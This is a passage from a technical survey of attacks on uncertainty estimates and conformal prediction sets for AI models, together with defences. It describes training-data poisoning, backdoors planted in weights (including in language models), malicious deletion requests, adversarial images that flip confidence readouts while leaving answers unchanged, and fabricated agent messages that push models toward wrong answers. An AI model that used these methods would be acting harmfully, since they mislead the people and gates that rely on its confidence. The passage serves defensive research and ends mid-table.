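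The first term is the share of questions whose right answer the tampering pushes out of the set, and the second is the share whose right answer it pulls in. Questions that stay on the same side of the threshold cancel out, however far their scores move. The identity holds whatever the direction of the change.

In Hu and Su's experiments, a model read fabricated messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer left the prediction set in 19.8% of cases and entered it in 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. The models often gave up their own correct answers, so the attack was not answer-preserving, and a drop in accuracy also reduces the lower bound on coverage.

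If the top answer is fixed and always in the set, an attacker can change coverage only within limits. In the system with 75% accuracy and 90% coverage, the attacker can remove the right answer from the set on at most 15% of questions, those where it is in the set but not ranked first. The attacker can add the right answer on at most the 10% of questions where it is missing. Coverage can end up anywhere from 75% to 100%.

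Large changes can also cancel out. If tampering removes the correct answer from the prediction sets for 8% of questions and adds it for another 8%, coverage is still 90%, but the sets now fail on different questions. If the losses are all in geometry, the gains are all elsewhere, and geometry makes up a fifth of the questions, coverage in geometry falls by 40 points. An auditor would find this only by measuring coverage within groups.

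Hu and Su also tested APS, and its coverage barely changed under attack. They do not count this as robustness, because the APS sets averaged 4.0 of 4 options on their data, and a set that contains every option always includes the correct answer.

### Tampering before and after calibration

The coverage proof holds for any score fixed in advance, including one from a corrupt model. If an attacker corrupts the model before calibration, and that same model scores both the calibration and live questions, the threshold adjusts so that average coverage still meets the target, and only the size of the prediction sets has to change.

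Suppose flattening gives every question's options the probabilities 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, and the top option is right 75% of the time. Calibrating after the flattening lowers the cut-off to 0.24, so every set holds all four options. Breaking the ties at random would bring coverage back to 90%. Each lower option would have to be included 60% of the time, since 75% + 0.6 × 25% = 90%, and the average set would then have 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 options. Accuracy and coverage would look normal, but set size would no longer help readers judge which answers to trust.

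If an attacker applies the same increasing function to every score, the prediction sets stay the same once the user recalibrates, because the order of the scores has not changed. An attacker who wants to affect the sets has to change that order, for example by making wrong candidates as plausible as right ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues aimed their attack at the training data for this reason. Their attacker adds a limited number of examples to the training data but cannot alter the questions the model later receives, so calibration and live questions remain exchangeable. The attacker tries to widen or narrow the prediction sets for chosen questions while keeping the predicted labels correct. Li, Chen and colleagues note that such attacks could also make coverage unequal between subgroups, which a marginal guarantee allows.

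Coverage fell when Hu and Su calibrated on answers given alone and tested with the fabricated messages present. When the messages were present during both calibration and testing, coverage returned to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

### Right answers with rejected traces

An attacker who changes only the traces can make a joint set over traces and answers fail, but not an answer-only set. This is because CoRAP's definition of success requires a right answer whose trace passes the admission check. Suppose a system has 75% accuracy, its sets contain the right answer on 90% of questions, and on 70% they also contain an admitted trace for it. If tampering leaves no trace that passes the check, joint coverage falls from 70% to zero, while accuracy and answer coverage stay the same. Accuracy therefore doesn't set a lower limit on joint coverage.

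An attacker may be able to make a trace fail CoRAP's published ROUGE-L check without making the reasoning worse, because the check penalises long traces. A 300-word trace that contains all 50 words of the reference in order scores 2 × 50/(300 + 50) = 0.29, above the cut-off of 0.2. If tampering makes the model add 200 words of repeated checking, the score falls to 2 × 50/(500 + 50) = 0.18 and the trace fails, although every step is still valid.

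The deployed system would not detect the loss, because it cannot run this check on live questions. The functions it does run measure probability instead. Li, Zhao and Huai define the quality of a pair as the average log-probability of its tokens, and the quality of an answer as its probability given the trace. A model can assign high probability to an invalid argument and to the answer that follows it.

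Tampering can also change the size of a joint set without changing any answer or trace. In the earlier example, the loop stops early only when the answer quality of the best pair reaches 0.80. If tampering lowers this quality from 0.95 to 0.75 in every sample, the loop runs until it has used its budget of 16 samples. The set could then hold 16 pairs that all give the answer 24, and a user who takes a large set as a sign of uncertainty would conclude that the answer is very uncertain.

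If the tampering comes before calibration, CoRAP may return nothing. With 1,500 calibration examples, α = 0.3 and 100 settings, a setting can pass with at most 398 failures. If tampering with the traces raises the best setting's failure rate to 35%, that setting will have about 525 failures, and the procedure will almost certainly abstain. The guarantee still holds, but the attacker has shut the system down without causing any wrong answers.

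An attacker could also target the verifier that performs the check, deliberately introducing the errors a faulty judge would make. If the attacker makes the verifier too lenient, calibration accepts thresholds that stop sampling too early, and an audit with the same verifier would miss the loss.

### What each access point can move

An attacker's options depend on which parts of the system they can reach. Hu and Su's attacker, for example, controls only the context, the text that accompanies a question, such as messages from other models. It cannot access the weights or the calibration data. The table assumes that the top answer never changes and always stays in the set.

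| Access point | What the attacker moves | Coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Scores on calibration and live questions | Average still meets the target; chosen groups can lose coverage | Larger or smaller |
| Weights, before calibration | Scores on calibration and live questions | Average still meets the target; chosen groups can lose coverage | Larger or smaller |
| Weights, after calibration | Scores on live questions | Anywhere from accuracy to 100% | Larger or smaller |
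| Calibration data | The threshold for every question | Lower after adding low scores, higher after adding high ones | Smaller after adding low scores, larger after adding high ones |
| Input | Scores on the altered question | Right answer can leave or enter that question's set, unless it is the top answer | Larger or smaller for that question |
| Context | Scores wherever the altered text appears | Anywhere from accuracy to 100% on those questions | Larger or smaller on those questions |
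| Verifier | Which traces count as valid | Fewer sets with a sound trace if it is too lenient | Smaller if too lenient; larger, or abstention, if too strict |

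## What attacks on uncertainty have achieved

Researchers have changed a model's reported uncertainty by tampering with its training data, its weights, and the images and messages it receives. In some experiments the model's answers also changed, so part of the drop in coverage comes from lower accuracy. In others the defender calibrated after the tampering, so coverage looks normal regardless of how the tampering affected the prediction sets.

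### Poisoned training data

Huai's group published the first poisoning attack on conformal prediction in 2024, before Li, Zhao and Huai's work on CoRAP. In the 2024 work, Li, Chen and colleagues studied image classifiers. They assumed an attacker who does not know the model's parameters or how the developer trains it, but who can publish altered images where the developer will collect them as training data.

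On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, poisoned images made up 2% of the training data. The average prediction set for the targeted images shrank almost as far as it could without becoming empty. The sizes after the attack below follow from the reported reductions:

| Score | Labels per set before | After | Reduction | Reduction if every set held one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the class probability | 2.00 | 1.04 | 48% | 50% |
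| Regularised APS | 2.84 | 1.31 | 54% | 65% |

The classifier mostly kept its predicted labels, and coverage stayed close to that of a clean model, as expected when calibration follows the poisoning.

Poisoning very little of the training data produced most of the effect. A slightly weaker version of the attack shrank the prediction sets by 36% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and by 46% at 2%. The attack also enlarged sets on a harder dataset, and existing defences against poisoning weakened it but did not stop it.

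The attack may not have caused all of the 48% reduction, however. With random noise in the same share of training images, the sets also shrank, though by less than 32%. Retraining alone could explain some of that. If the targeted images had unusually large sets under one trained model, their sets would often be smaller under another, even one trained on clean data. Retraining on clean data and measuring the same images would show how much of the reduction is due to chance.

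### A backdoor in the weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular cue appears in the input. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built one that changes a language model's uncertainty. Their attacker takes an openly available model, trains it further and passes it on. The attacker also needs the cue to appear in the victim's questions.

They tested Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B on multiple-choice questions with six options. They aimed to make each model keep its top answer but spread its probability almost evenly over all the options when the cue was present. An attack on a question succeeded if uncertainty rose. They measured uncertainty by conformal set size and by entropy, and reported the lower of the two success rates. In the main test, that rate was 97.2% for Yi-34B and 100% for the other three models. About 2,000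 training questions were enough.

These rates measure how often uncertainty rose, but not by how much. A set that grew from one option to two counts the same as one that grew from one to six. The backdoor also only raises uncertainty, which makes people distrust answers that deserve trust. Hiding doubt about a wrong answer would need a different backdoor, which the team did not test.

The backdoor carried over well to new conditions in every model except Mistral. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral but stayed at 100% for the other three models. On biomedical questions with four options, it fell to 57.2% for Mistral and remained high for the others. The step-by-step test is the closest this work comes to testing a reasoning model, but it changed only the prompt, and none of the four models had training in long reasoning.

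### Deletion requests

Both of these attacks work by adding something to the training process. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from Huai's group, showed that removing data can also distort uncertainty. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data, and machine unlearning removes that data's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. The attacker poses as an ordinary data provider and asks the company to delete carefully chosen examples. The team considered attackers who know everything about the model and attackers who can only study substitutes they have trained themselves.

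The aim was to preserve the predicted labels while making the classifier overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. The table gives the calibration error on CIFAR-10, which is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Source of the confidence | Before | After random deletions | After chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.338 |
| Average over several models | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.287 |
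| Probability after temperature scaling | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.242 |
| Probability after isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.206 |

Random deletions had almost no effect, so the damage came from the choice of examples. The error still roughly doubled in the last two rows, which use standard corrections for overconfidence.

A new conformal threshold could not fully undo the damage either, because the attack raises the model's confidence on some images and lowers it on others, which changes the order of the scores. Qian and colleagues also attacked conformal prediction on a medical image dataset and presented the outcome as a chart with example images.

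Deletion requests usually arrive after a system is in use, so coverage can fall if the owner keeps the old threshold. When the team compared this attack with older ones that cause wrong labels, they measured the errors only on images whose label had stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't show how often that happens.

### Altered images that enlarge the sets

An attacker who can alter a live input does not need access to training. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* introduced OPSA, short for "optimal size attack", in June 2025. The attacker knows the classifier's internals and the image's true label, and makes small changes to the image so that as many wrong labels as possible become plausible. The classifiers below had training designed to resist altered images. The standard attack in the table is an older one that tries to cause wrong labels:

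| Dataset | Labels per set, clean | After the standard attack | After OPSA | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy after OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8.81 | 32.04 | 32.30 | 51.6% | 27.6% |

OPSA made the prediction sets roughly three to four times larger, but accuracy fell by about 25 points, so the attack does not preserve answers. Targeting set size also added very little, since the standard attack enlarged the sets nearly as much. This suggests that most of the extra uncertainty reflects real confusion about the image, because a classifier that has become wrong half the time should return larger sets.

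Coverage stayed near 90% because the team attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. This is a fair way to measure how much less informative the sets become. In deployment, however, an attacker can alter live images more easily than an existing calibration set, and a threshold calibrated on unaltered images would no longer fit the altered ones. These results do not measure how far coverage would then fall.

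### Altered images that leave the answer identical

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) reports a stricter experiment on four models that answer questions about images: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's weights, and can change each colour value in the image by at most 8 levels out of 255. The team generated each answer again from the altered image and excluded questions where the new answer was not byte-for-byte identical, at most 1.3% in any test.

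The researchers attacked seven confidence readouts rather than prediction sets, including the probability of the answer's tokens and several small classifiers, called probes, trained on the model's internal activations. Testing these on four models and three benchmarks gave 84 cases. In each case, they measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect readout scores 1, a coin flip scores 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking scores 0.

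The median readout scored between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack, depending on the model and benchmark, and at most 0.09 afterwards. In 83 of the 84 cases the score fell below 0.5, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The other case scored 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The attacker in this test had the large advantage of knowing which answers were right. Such an attacker can lower the confidence of every right answer and raise that of every wrong one, so any readout that moves far enough will rank wrong answers above right ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on the damage.

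They also tested an attacker without this knowledge, who assumes that confident answers are right and unconfident ones wrong. Scores for the two readouts in this test fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is a much weaker effect but still below chance for every model and benchmark. Some of the difference is unavoidable because the attacker's only guide is the signal under attack. Exactly reversing a ranking that scored 0.80, for example, gives 0.20, not 0. This attack is therefore weaker against a readout that contains less information.

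An attack that keeps the answer fixed can still change the model's other probabilities, so a defender might try to detect it by monitoring them. The team repeated the attack with a limit on how much the whole distribution over next tokens could change. For one of the probes, an average of 62% of the effect remained. With Gemma, 83% to 93% of the effect remained, and the model's sampled outputs looked no different from those on clean images.

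The practical harm depends on what the readout controls. The team built a gate that accepts confident answers and withholds the rest, and set its threshold so that it accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made the gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For InternVL on a benchmark about which objects appear in a picture, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 74.4% to 18.2% under attack. Half the answers in that test set were wrong by design. After adjusting for each model's normal error rate, the team found that an attack aimed directly at the gate made the system less accurate than accepting every answer, for all four models on all three benchmarks.

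An abstention rule such as COIN would be vulnerable in the same way if it used one of these readouts, because its threshold also comes from clean questions.

The attack requires the model's weights and a separate calculation for each image, and the altered images had little effect on other models. The team did not attack uncertainty estimates based on repeated sampling, except in one check of self-consistency outside the main results.

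### Longer answers are harder to exploit

Most answers in those tests were short. When the team asked three of the models to explain their reasoning, their answers were typically 77 to 97 tokens long. Molmo's answers were fairly long even without that request. Keeping a long answer identical is difficult, and only about 3% of the attack's steps did so.

The results were mixed. The score of the answer's token probability collapsed on all four models, to as little as 0.08. The two probes that the team tested behaved differently from model to model:

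| Model | Probe scores, clean | Probe scores under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 and 0.60 | 0.38 and 0.40 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.68 and 0.62 | 0.43 and 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-2B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B | not broken down here | 0.58 to 0.62 |

The probes on InternVL and LLaVA stayed above chance. Model size, answer length and reasoning training did not explain why the models differed, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not identify a cause.

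### Misleading messages from other agents

The attack that needs the least access also provides the most direct evidence about conformal coverage. In September 2026, Hu and Su studied systems in which several language models read one another's answers. The defender calibrates while each model answers alone. The attacker then adds fabricated messages that all support the same wrong answer.

In the divisor question, the earlier cut-off means an option needs a probability of at least 0.19 to enter the set, and the model on its own returns {18, 24}. If the model then reads several messages in favour of 18 and gives 18 a probability of 0.80 and 24 a probability of 0.12, the set shrinks to {18}, which is wrong.

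The main test used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on school science and one on common misconceptions. At a 90% target, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%, averaged over three sets of fabricated messages. The earlier figures for right answers leaving the prediction set (19.8%) and entering it (3.2%) come from the first of those three message sets.

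Coverage fell only when the messages were unanimous and wrong. When they disagreed, or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. The fall also depended on the target coverage. With a 95% target, coverage fell to 86.4%, but with a 99% target it did not fall, because the prediction sets already held nearly every option.

Coverage fell more on harder questions. In a larger test with six models, it fell from 96.6% to 84.7% on school science, from 90.3% to 65.7% on a set of reasoning puzzles, and from 87.7% to 62.3% on MMLU-Pro.

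#### The low-confidence subgroup

Hu and Su then averaged the four models' probabilities and treated the result as a single system. Its overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. Coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4% on the tenth of questions whose right answers had only just qualified for the set when the models answered alone.

The second figure is imprecise because it rests on only about 30 questions, a tenth of the 300 that the run put to each of four models (1,200 question-model pairs in all). Repeating the random split 2,000 times averages out the luck of the split but adds no new questions. If 14 of 30 sets contained the right answer, the 95% interval would run from 28% to 66%. Even the top of that range is well below 87%, so the fall is real, but its size is uncertain.

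An attacker needs the answer key to identify exactly this group, but attackers without it did almost as much damage to the questions they chose. One who targeted the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence lowered coverage on them from 92.2% to 51.9%. One who saw only the prediction sets lowered it by 37.9 points, and one who used an unrelated model to guess which questions were hard lowered it by 36.4 points. Attacking a random 10% lowered it by 14.3 points.

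Because the attack targeted just the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence, overall coverage fell only to 86.0%. An auditor running the one-sided test described earlier would need about 390 labelled questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Those questions would have to come from live use, with the messages included, because coverage would still be 90% on questions put to each model alone.

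#### Differences between models, and the lost accuracy

The models varied widely. In the table, each model has its own threshold, and each started with about 90% coverage overall and 87% on its low-confidence group:

| Model | Switched its answer | Overall coverage with the messages | Coverage on the low-confidence group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 60.1% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
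| Mistral-7B | 31.2% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.2% | 90.1% | 70.6% |

Gemma's overall coverage did not change, but its coverage on the low-confidence group fell by 16 points, so gains on other questions must have offset the losses. The larger Qwen2.5-32B was no safer. It was the most confident of the models when it answered alone, but its coverage fell to 63.0% overall and 30.3% on its low-confidence group.

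The first column shows how often answers changed. In a typical split, the combined system went from a right answer to a wrong one on 64 of about 150 test questions. These changes alone would lower accuracy by roughly 43 points, not counting any answers that improved, while coverage fell by about 14 points. So someone who checked the answers would have noticed the attack sooner than someone who checked only coverage.

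The prediction sets reflected some of the confusion. When the messages were present, the share of the combined system's sets with a single option fell from 44.6% to 9.2%. A system that refers uncertain questions to a person would therefore do so more often, but it could still sometimes act on the attacker's answer without asking anyone.

### What carries over to reasoning models

None of these studies attacks the conformal sets of a large reasoning model. The evidence comes from image classifiers, multiple-choice systems and confidence scores. The joint sets of traces and answers that CoRAP builds have not been tested against attacks. How much of the evidence applies to reasoning models depends on who can access the model and how the user computes the score.

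To carry out the attacks designed to preserve answers, an attacker needed either influence over training or both the model's weights and control of the image. That is a realistic concern for someone who downloads a modified open model from a stranger, but less so for a user of a closed model, who has to trust the provider anyway. Misleading messages need no such access and could reach either kind of user wherever a model reads text that others have written, but in the experiments so far they also changed many of the answers.

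A backdoor like the one built by Zeng and colleagues would be easier to notice in a reasoning model that answers each question many times. Their backdoor didn't change which option was most probable, so a system that always picks that option would give the same answer as before. But if six options have nearly equal probabilities, a system that samples its answer will return the top one only a little more than one time in six, and repeated runs would disagree. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to keep one answer clearly ahead across the samples, which limits how uncertain the model can be made to look.

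When a model's samples rarely differ, an attacker has little doubt to hide but could very easily create false doubt. In the earlier example, 92 of the 99 calibration questions produced 20 identical answers, so their prediction sets held only one answer and an attacker trying to hide doubt would have nothing to remove. At α = 0.20 the threshold in that example was 0, so one different answer among the 20 samples would give the leading answer a score of 0.05 and leave the set empty, even though the majority answer had not changed.

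The vision-language results are most relevant to CoRAP, whose published tests also used models that take images. CoRAP judges its samples by their token probabilities, and a readout of that kind collapsed on all four models even when answers were long. Two differences make the outcome of an attack on CoRAP hard to predict. CoRAP draws up to 16 samples from the same image, so an attacker would have to control all their answers with one alteration, whereas Khanmohammadi and colleagues held a single answer fixed. But they required every token to stay the same, while an attacker on a reasoning model could let the trace change freely and preserve only the final answer, which is a much looser condition.

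It is also unknown whether long reasoning protects a model from misleading messages. A reasoning model can reject a false claim about a maths problem by working out the answer. It cannot check an obscure fact this way, and more reasoning may only make it more confident, as in the tests by Mei and colleagues. Hu and Su measured large losses on reasoning puzzles, but in models without long reasoning traces, so their results do not answer the question.

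To test this directly, researchers could calibrate a reasoning model on questions it answers alone, then add the misleading messages and measure accuracy, coverage and set size together. For joint sets, they would also need to judge the traces, because a model could keep the right answer while adopting a false argument from the messages.

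## Defences and what they cost

Every defence against tampering with uncertainty estimates assumes something about the attacker. The strongest guarantees assume that the attacker can alter an input only slightly. Others require the defender to reproduce the attack in advance, or assume that the attacker controls only a few data points. Protected data and monitoring work against a wider range of attackers but guarantee less. The worked examples are original calculations unless the text names a source.

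### When the attacker can alter the input only slightly

Suppose no permitted change to a question can move any candidate answer's nonconformity score by more than 0.05. In the divisor question, the threshold at α = 0.10 is 0.81. A right answer that scores at or below 0.81 without tampering scores at most 0.86 after tampering. Raising the threshold to 0.86 therefore keeps every right answer that the original set would have kept, and coverage stays at or above 90%.

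The price depends on how many wrong answers score just above the old threshold:

| Error level α | Threshold | Set | Raised threshold | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.61 | {24} | 0.66 | {24} |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | {18, 24} | 0.86 | {18, 24} |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | {18, 24, 30} | 0.98 | {12, 18, 24, 30} |

An attacker can still enlarge the set. At α = 0.10, lowering the score of the answer 30 from 0.88 to 0.83 would add it. A second, lower threshold of 0.76 bounds how much an attacker could have changed the set. Any answer that scores 0.76 or less under tampering would have scored at most 0.81 without it, so it belongs in the original set. The original set therefore lies between the sets at 0.76 and 0.86, here {24} and {18, 24}. A user who sees both sets knows how far an attacker could have moved the set size, although only the larger set has the coverage guarantee.

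For images, the bound on the score usually comes from randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image and scores each copy. A small alteration has little effect on the overall result, because the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily. If a share p of the copies passes some test, then after an alteration of size r at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

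still passes, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 60% and an alteration half as large as the noise, the share cannot fall below 40%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues built their 2024 method, CAS, on bounds of this kind. It uses the whole distribution of noisy scores, which gives smaller sets than an earlier method based on their average. But it needs thousands of model runs per image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, found that CAS sets grew sharply with fewer than 2,000 runs. On ImageNet, the sets contained all 1,000 classes at a 90% coverage target even with 2,000 runs.

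Their own method, BinCP, records only whether each noisy score passes a cut-off. In most of their tests, a label had to pass on 60% of the copies, and the formula lowers this to 40% in the example above. Yes-or-no results allow a tighter margin for sampling error, so 150 runs were enough on CIFAR-10. Its prediction sets were also smaller than those from CAS.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, a method that needs only one noisy run per input. RCP1 calibrates at a stricter level so that coverage under attack cannot fall below the target. For a 90% target, that level is 93.7% when the alteration is a quarter as large as the noise, 96.3% when it is half as large, and 98.9% when the two are equal. The 98.9% level requires at least 88 calibration examples. RCP1's prediction sets were about as large as those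 BinCP produced with 70 to 110 runs. The guarantee averages over the noise, so the defender has to draw fresh noise for each input. An attacker can break coverage if the noise is fixed.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead uses networks whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. This rate gives the bound directly, but the defender must use a network built that way.

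These guarantees cover small alterations. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* notes that early work on robust sets tested alterations of size 0.125 on CIFAR images, while researchers who study attacks commonly use 0.5.

Text has no simple counterpart to a small change in pixel values. Deleting the 0 from "360" in the divisor question changes the right answer from 24 to 9, while adding a page of irrelevant text might change nothing. For binary data, CAS can also assume a limit on the number of flipped entries, so a text version could assume a limit on the number of changed words. But some short messages change the scores too much for a useful bound. In Hu and Su's tests, fabricated messages lowered the probability that Gemma-2-9B gave the right answer by 0.151 on average, and coverage held up better for Gemma than for the other models. An option needed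 a probability of only 0.0005 to enter Gemma's sets, so allowing for even a hundredth of that 0.151 drop would admit every option.

Smoothing might suit reasoning models that read pictures, such as those in the CoRAP experiments, but its published tests used image classifiers and models of graph data. The strictest limit on the failure rate in the CoRAP experiments was 30%. RCP1's formula suggests that a CoRAP system would need a much lower failure rate, about 15%, on noisy but untampered pictures to stay within that limit under an alteration half as large as the noise.

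### When the defender can reproduce the attack

If the defender applies the same attack to the calibration images that the attacker applies to live ones, the two become exchangeable again and coverage returns to its target. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the two attacks differ in strength. For small attacks,

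loss of coverage ≈ g × s × (live strength − calibration strength),

where s is how fast the attack lowers the right label's probability and g is the density of scores near the threshold. (The published theorem predicts twice this loss, apparently because of a slip in the algebra.) Coverage therefore falls below the target when the live attack is stronger than expected, and rises above it when the attack is weaker.

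The experiments used image classifiers and a 90% target. The table shows a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with strength measured as the largest change to any colour value, in levels out of 255. The calibration attack had a strength of 8:

| Attack strength in training | Coverage, live attack of 2 | Live attack of 8 | Live attack of 14 | Labels per set, live attack of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
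| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

With a training strength of 4, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for live attacks of 6 to 11 levels. Calibrating at 16 levels moved this range of attacks to 14 to 20 levels and enlarged the prediction sets from about 4.4 labels to 5.3. The defender therefore has to guess the attack's strength, and a high guess gives users larger sets even when nobody attacks.

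The last two rows contradict the approximation, because coverage is lowest for the weakest attack. The sets also look too small. If few sets were empty, an average of 1.11 labels with 90% coverage implies that the classifier still ranked the right label first on roughly 80% of attacked images. In *The Pitfalls and Promise*, a classifier trained against attacks of 8 levels was right on only 47.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

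That test used a stronger collection of attacks, whereas Qian and Xing used one fast, simple attack for training, calibration and testing. Heavy training against a simple attack can teach a classifier to resist only that attack, which probably explains both oddities. If so, the 90% coverage would not hold against a different attack of the same size.

Training on attacked images (adversarial training) is still useful. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* reports that without it, sets under attack contained nearly every label, compared with 1.03 labels on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on CIFAR-100. Standard adversarial training reduced sets under attack to 2.54 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14.29 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a variant called MART raised accuracy under attack from 24.9% to 27.4%, but it also increased set size to 15.26 labels and lowered accuracy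 on unaltered images from 68.9% to 59.7%. Developers should therefore compare training methods by set size as well as accuracy.

Two training methods directly target the size of prediction sets. *The Pitfalls and Promise* adds a penalty for spreading probability over many labels and gives more weight to examples likely to shrink the sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* trains the model against the paper's own attack, which enlarges the sets, using one part of the training data to set the threshold and another to make the sets smaller. Both methods require access to the model's weights and a new training run, so customers of a closed model cannot use them.

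### Calibrating with misleading messages present

Hu and Su restored 90% coverage by calibrating with the fabricated messages present. This lowered the probability an option needed for inclusion from 0.103 to 0.009, so the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Coverage on the low-confidence group rose from 47.4% to 83.9%. A system that acts alone only when the set holds one option could do so on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack.

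Weighted conformal prediction made no difference. It corrects for a change in the mix of questions, but the questions here were the same, so every weight was 1. Treating the messages as part of the question doesn't solve this, because the attacker can change the messages after the defender has estimated the weights.

Giving each model its own threshold corrected a misleading result but did not solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B had seemed immune under a shared threshold, with 99.3% coverage, because the other models had lowered the required probability. With its own threshold, its coverage fell below the 90% target, as Qwen's and Mistral's had in the earlier comparison.

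Lowering the error level to α = 0.05 helped only partly. The average prediction set under attack grew to 3.3 options, slightly more than with the successful repair, but coverage was still 21 percentage points below the 95% target among the low-confidence questions just inside the new threshold.

Hu and Su object that calibrating with the messages present requires the defender to know in advance which questions the attacker will target. Their ideas for future work include a worst-case version that could avoid this requirement. The defender would ask the model each calibration question without a message, then with each kind of message on a fixed list, and calibrate on the highest nonconformity score that the right answer receives for each question.

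If a new question's worst score is at or below the threshold, the set contains the right answer no matter which message on the list the attacker picks. The original ranking proof applies to the worst scores, so coverage is at least 90% even if the attacker chooses a different message for every question.

The sets would be at least as large as those calibrated on any single kind of message. Hu and Su's data include seven conditions, one of which has the model answering alone, so 1,000 calibration questions would require 7,000 runs, or 140,000 for a reasoning model sampled 20 times per question in each condition. The guarantee would not cover messages outside the list. Hu and Su did not test a reasoning model, and a model with long traces might respond quite differently to the same messages.

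### When the attacker controls a few data points

A simple defence against edited calibration scores is to set the threshold at a higher rank. With 1,000 scores and α = 0.10, the usual threshold is the 901st smallest score. A defender who fears up to 20 edits can use the 921st instead. Even if all 20 edited scores are very low, this threshold is no lower than the 901st smallest of the unedited scores. Without an attack, expected coverage is 921/1,001, or 92.0%, about two points more than needed.

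This works for up to 99 edits. With more than that, there is no finite threshold. The limit is lower for open-ended questions, because the model may never sample the right answer. If that happens on 60 of the calibration questions, the defender can tolerate only 39 edits.

CAS refines this by calculating how far each permitted edit could move the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with only 100 to 150 calibration images, where one wrong label was enough to lower ordinary coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%. With the defence, the results on untampered data were:

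| What the attacker may change in the calibration set | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| One label | 91.6% | 1.58 |
| Two labels | 92.3% | 1.62 |
| Three images, each by at most 0.12 | 94.6% | 1.84 |
| Every image, by at most 0.12 | 97.7% | 3.17 |
| Every image, by at most 0.25 | 99.6% | 7.32 |

Protection against a few edits enlarges the prediction sets only slightly, but by the last row most sets contain more than half of the ten labels. When the attacker can alter every calibration image, the threshold is close to the one CAS uses against altered live images, so the last two rows also indicate how large the sets become with that protection.

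Scholten and Günnemann extend the certificate to the training data. They split the training data into separate parts and train one classifier on each. They then calibrate on separate parts of the calibration data and combine the resulting prediction sets. A poisoned example can therefore affect only one classifier or one threshold. In a simplified version with 100 classifiers that each cast one vote, five poisoned training examples can change a label's share of the votes by at most 0.05. The defender can then raise the threshold by 0.05, as in the first example.

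Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each classifier and each threshold. Each of the 100 classifiers learns from 1% of the training data, and dividing 1,000 calibration examples into ten parts leaves 100 for each threshold, so coverage varies with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The certificate also holds for far fewer poisoned examples than known attacks have used. In the CIFAR-10 attack by Huai's group, poisoning 0.5% of the training data produced most of the effect. That would be 250 of the dataset's usual 50,000 training images, enough to put at least one in every classifier's training data.

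Training 100 large reasoning models on separate data is unrealistic. A team could still partition the data for a small component, such as a classifier that turns signals from the reasoning trace into a confidence score. This would protect the classifier but not the reasoning model that supplies the signals.

### Controls that do not depend on one kind of attack

Operational controls can catch some tampering that the methods above do not cover, but none of them guarantees coverage under attack:

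| Control | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access and checksums for calibration data | Later edits to questions, answer keys or scores | Bad examples already present at approval | Access management and an initial review |
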